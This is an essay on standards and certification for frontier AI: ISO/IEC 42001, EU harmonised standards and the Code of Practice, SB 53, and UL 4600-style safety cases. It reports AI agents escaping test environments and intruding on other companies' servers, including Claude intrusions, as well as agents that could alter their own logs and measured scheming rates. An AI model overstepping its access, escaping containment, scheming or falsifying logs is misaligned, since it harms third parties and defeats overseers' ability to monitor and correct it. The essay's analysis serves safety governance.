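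Anthropic had been certified for 18 months when it disclosed the three intrusions by its Claude models. It found and reported the cases itself, as a company with a working management system should, so the intrusions don't show that the certificate was wrong. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence that Claude would stay within its limits had misunderstood it. CEPA similarly warns that certification doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate or that Claude can't be misused.

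There is still a good argument for assessing the company. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers change their models almost weekly, and recommends regulating the company instead of the model. A certificate for one version could be out of date within days, while a company's practices last longer. But frontier AI has only company-level certificates. Carmakers also expect their suppliers to have certified quality management, but they don't accept that certificate in place of evidence that the brakes work.

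### Europe's late standards

Once the European Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the company broke the law.

The Commission first asked for standards under the AI Act in May 2023, covering ten areas that included risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The drafting fell far behind. Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the scale of the task and to disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised concerns about transparency and the range of experts on the drafting committee.

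In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up delayed standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that does well in public consultation can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to build their processes around a text with known faults.

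The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for the quality management the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't serve this purpose because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's. EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then, lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the shortage of standards as one reason.

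So EN 18286 lets a company prepare for duties that don't apply yet. It also does little for frontier models, because the standards in progress deal with high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission was holding them back until it saw how the Code of Practice worked, which could leave developers without legal certainty until at least 2030.

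### The Code of Practice as a substitute

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does much of what a standard would do. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They finished in July 2025 after about ten months, less than a third of the time EN 18286 took.

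The code is also much closer to a hazard list than ISO/IEC 42001 is. Developers that sign its safety chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But they decide for themselves how much of each risk is acceptable.

A developer that follows the code can use this as evidence of compliance, but it doesn't get the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would create. Suppose the Commission doubts that a developer tests its models properly for biological risks. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard covering those tests, the Commission would have to show that the developer had still broken the law. A developer can also reject the code and demonstrate compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

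The code's weaker legal effect may be an advantage for now, because mistakes in it do less harm. If a harmonised standard from 2025 had not covered agents that attack other companies during a test, a developer could have cited it to resist demands for better containment.

### American guidance and SB 53

The main American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and has no official certificate. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of AI models and, in February 2026, announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. CAISI can't make any standard compulsory, though the SAFE AI Act would change that.

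The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, publishes papers on how its members test for dangerous capabilities and organise their safety frameworks. In 2025, its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The papers are useful because their authors have access to the models, but the forum can't penalise a member that ignores them.

California's SB 53 could give such standards more force. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name a standard or require the developer to adopt one. But the developer must comply with its own framework, so it could face a penalty if it promised there to follow a testing standard and then skipped the tests.

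This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to write that the company "considers" relevant standards, without promising to follow any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes how much detail California should demand in a framework as an open question. If the state accepts vague wording, the duty to describe standards will achieve very little. The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" also presumably covers the forum's papers, which the developers' own staff help to write.

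### A UL 4600 for frontier AI

UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (ANSI, 2020), is easier to copy than most safety standards because writing it didn't require agreement on how safe a system must be. The standard notes that many of its prompts would apply to other types of autonomous system.

The three driving standards suggest how engineers could analyse an AI agent that escapes from a test. A wrongly configured firewall might leave the test environment open, which is a malfunction of the kind ISO 26262 covers. Or every component might work as designed, but nobody expected the agent to look for the answers on another company's servers. That is a SOTIF problem. A UL 4600 for AI could then include prompts drawn from the Hugging Face intrusion:

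- How would staff notice that an agent had left the test environment?
- Could the agent alter the logs that staff rely on?
- If another company reported an attack, how quickly could the developer check whether its own agents were responsible?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) review the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched since 2024, including work at the UK's AI Security Institute. One is a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to help with dangerous cyberattacks. Another covers controls on a model that might be working against its developer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also mention safety cases in their safety frameworks.

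Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think much of this work misses what makes safety cases useful. They mainly object that it justifies a finished model by pointing out that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced its risks throughout the design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to begin before training, continue until the developer retires the model, and include decisions such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data.

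The comparison with engines is fair but limited. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but AI developers often can't explain why a change in training altered a model's behaviour, so they have to rely more on tests. Training records would still help an assessor, for instance by showing that the developer had trained the model on questions similar to those in the safety test.

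A safety case can also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed the danger that caused the fire. A commercial AI developer could make the same mistake under more time pressure.

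Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry makes sense, because a team assigned to argue that a model is safe has a reason to overlook signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks. Either way, someone outside the team should look for flaws in the argument. UL 4600 covers independent assessment, and an AI version should require it from people who can see the training records.

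### Which hazards, and how much risk?

Everyone agrees that a robotaxi shouldn't hit a pedestrian, but Feakins and colleagues find no such agreement on which hazards belong in an AI safety case. One influential paper counts only catastrophes involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, a higher threshold than SB 53's. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches such a threshold, and who should decide.

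Engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, however large or small the harm. Low sun, for example, is a hazard even on days when nobody crosses the road. An AI standard could likewise treat an agent's ability to falsify logs as a hazard without first estimating how many people it might kill.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) offers a more methodical way to build the list. It borrows a method from system safety in which analysts diagram a system's controls and ask how each could go wrong. For example, staff might fail to order an agent to shut down, order it too late, or do so while the agent is halfway through changing a hospital's records. The analysts then work out what could lead to each failure. This method can find dangers that don't depend on any component breaking, but it needs someone who knows how the controls really work.

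Even with a good list, developers would have to decide how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. At the lower rate, a developer running 100,000 comparable tasks a day could still see up to 1,000 cases. A car engineer could use the target for dangerous hardware failures in ISO 26262, but AI engineers have no agreed target, so the developer has to choose its own.

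### Slow committees and scarce expertise

SOTIF took 41 months to go from an interim specification to a full standard. If a developer produced models as often as Anthropic produced unreleased ones in autumn 2026, it would produce about 30 in that time. A standard that specified how to test one kind of model could be useless before it was published.

Prompts such as "Can an agent alter its own logs?" stay relevant longer than test scores and will still make sense after several new models. UL has also revised UL 4600 faster than ISO usually revises its standards. According to UL, the second edition came out in March 2022, just under two years after the first, and the third followed a year later. An AI standard could have a stable core and a separate list of hazards that a small committee updates after each serious incident.

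Ball considers government regulation and conventional standards-setting too slow for frontier AI. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Competing certifiers could update their requirements quickly, and legal protection would give developers a much stronger reason to join than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

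The drawbacks are serious, though. If a certifier overlooked a weakness and a customer exploited it, the victim might have no claim against the developer. Certifiers would also compete for developers' business, which could reward leniency. Ball includes safeguards against falling standards, but they would depend on the government being able to tell weak certifiers from strong ones.

Writing standards for frontier AI requires expertise, most of which is inside AI companies. Carmakers' engineers also dominate many vehicle committees, but outsiders know a lot about driving hazards. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600. Anyone can observe how low sun affects a camera, but outside experts can study an unreleased AI model's behavior only if its developer agrees.

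Experts also change employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Ball, who advised the project, now works at OpenAI. These moves can spread knowledge in both directions, but they leave few people who understand frontier models and have no connection to a developer.

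A standards committee could include developers' staff without letting them control it, and could pay independent researchers to take part. It would also need details of real failures, including the confidential incident reports that developers send to California. Without these, it would have to rely on whatever the developers chose to tell it.
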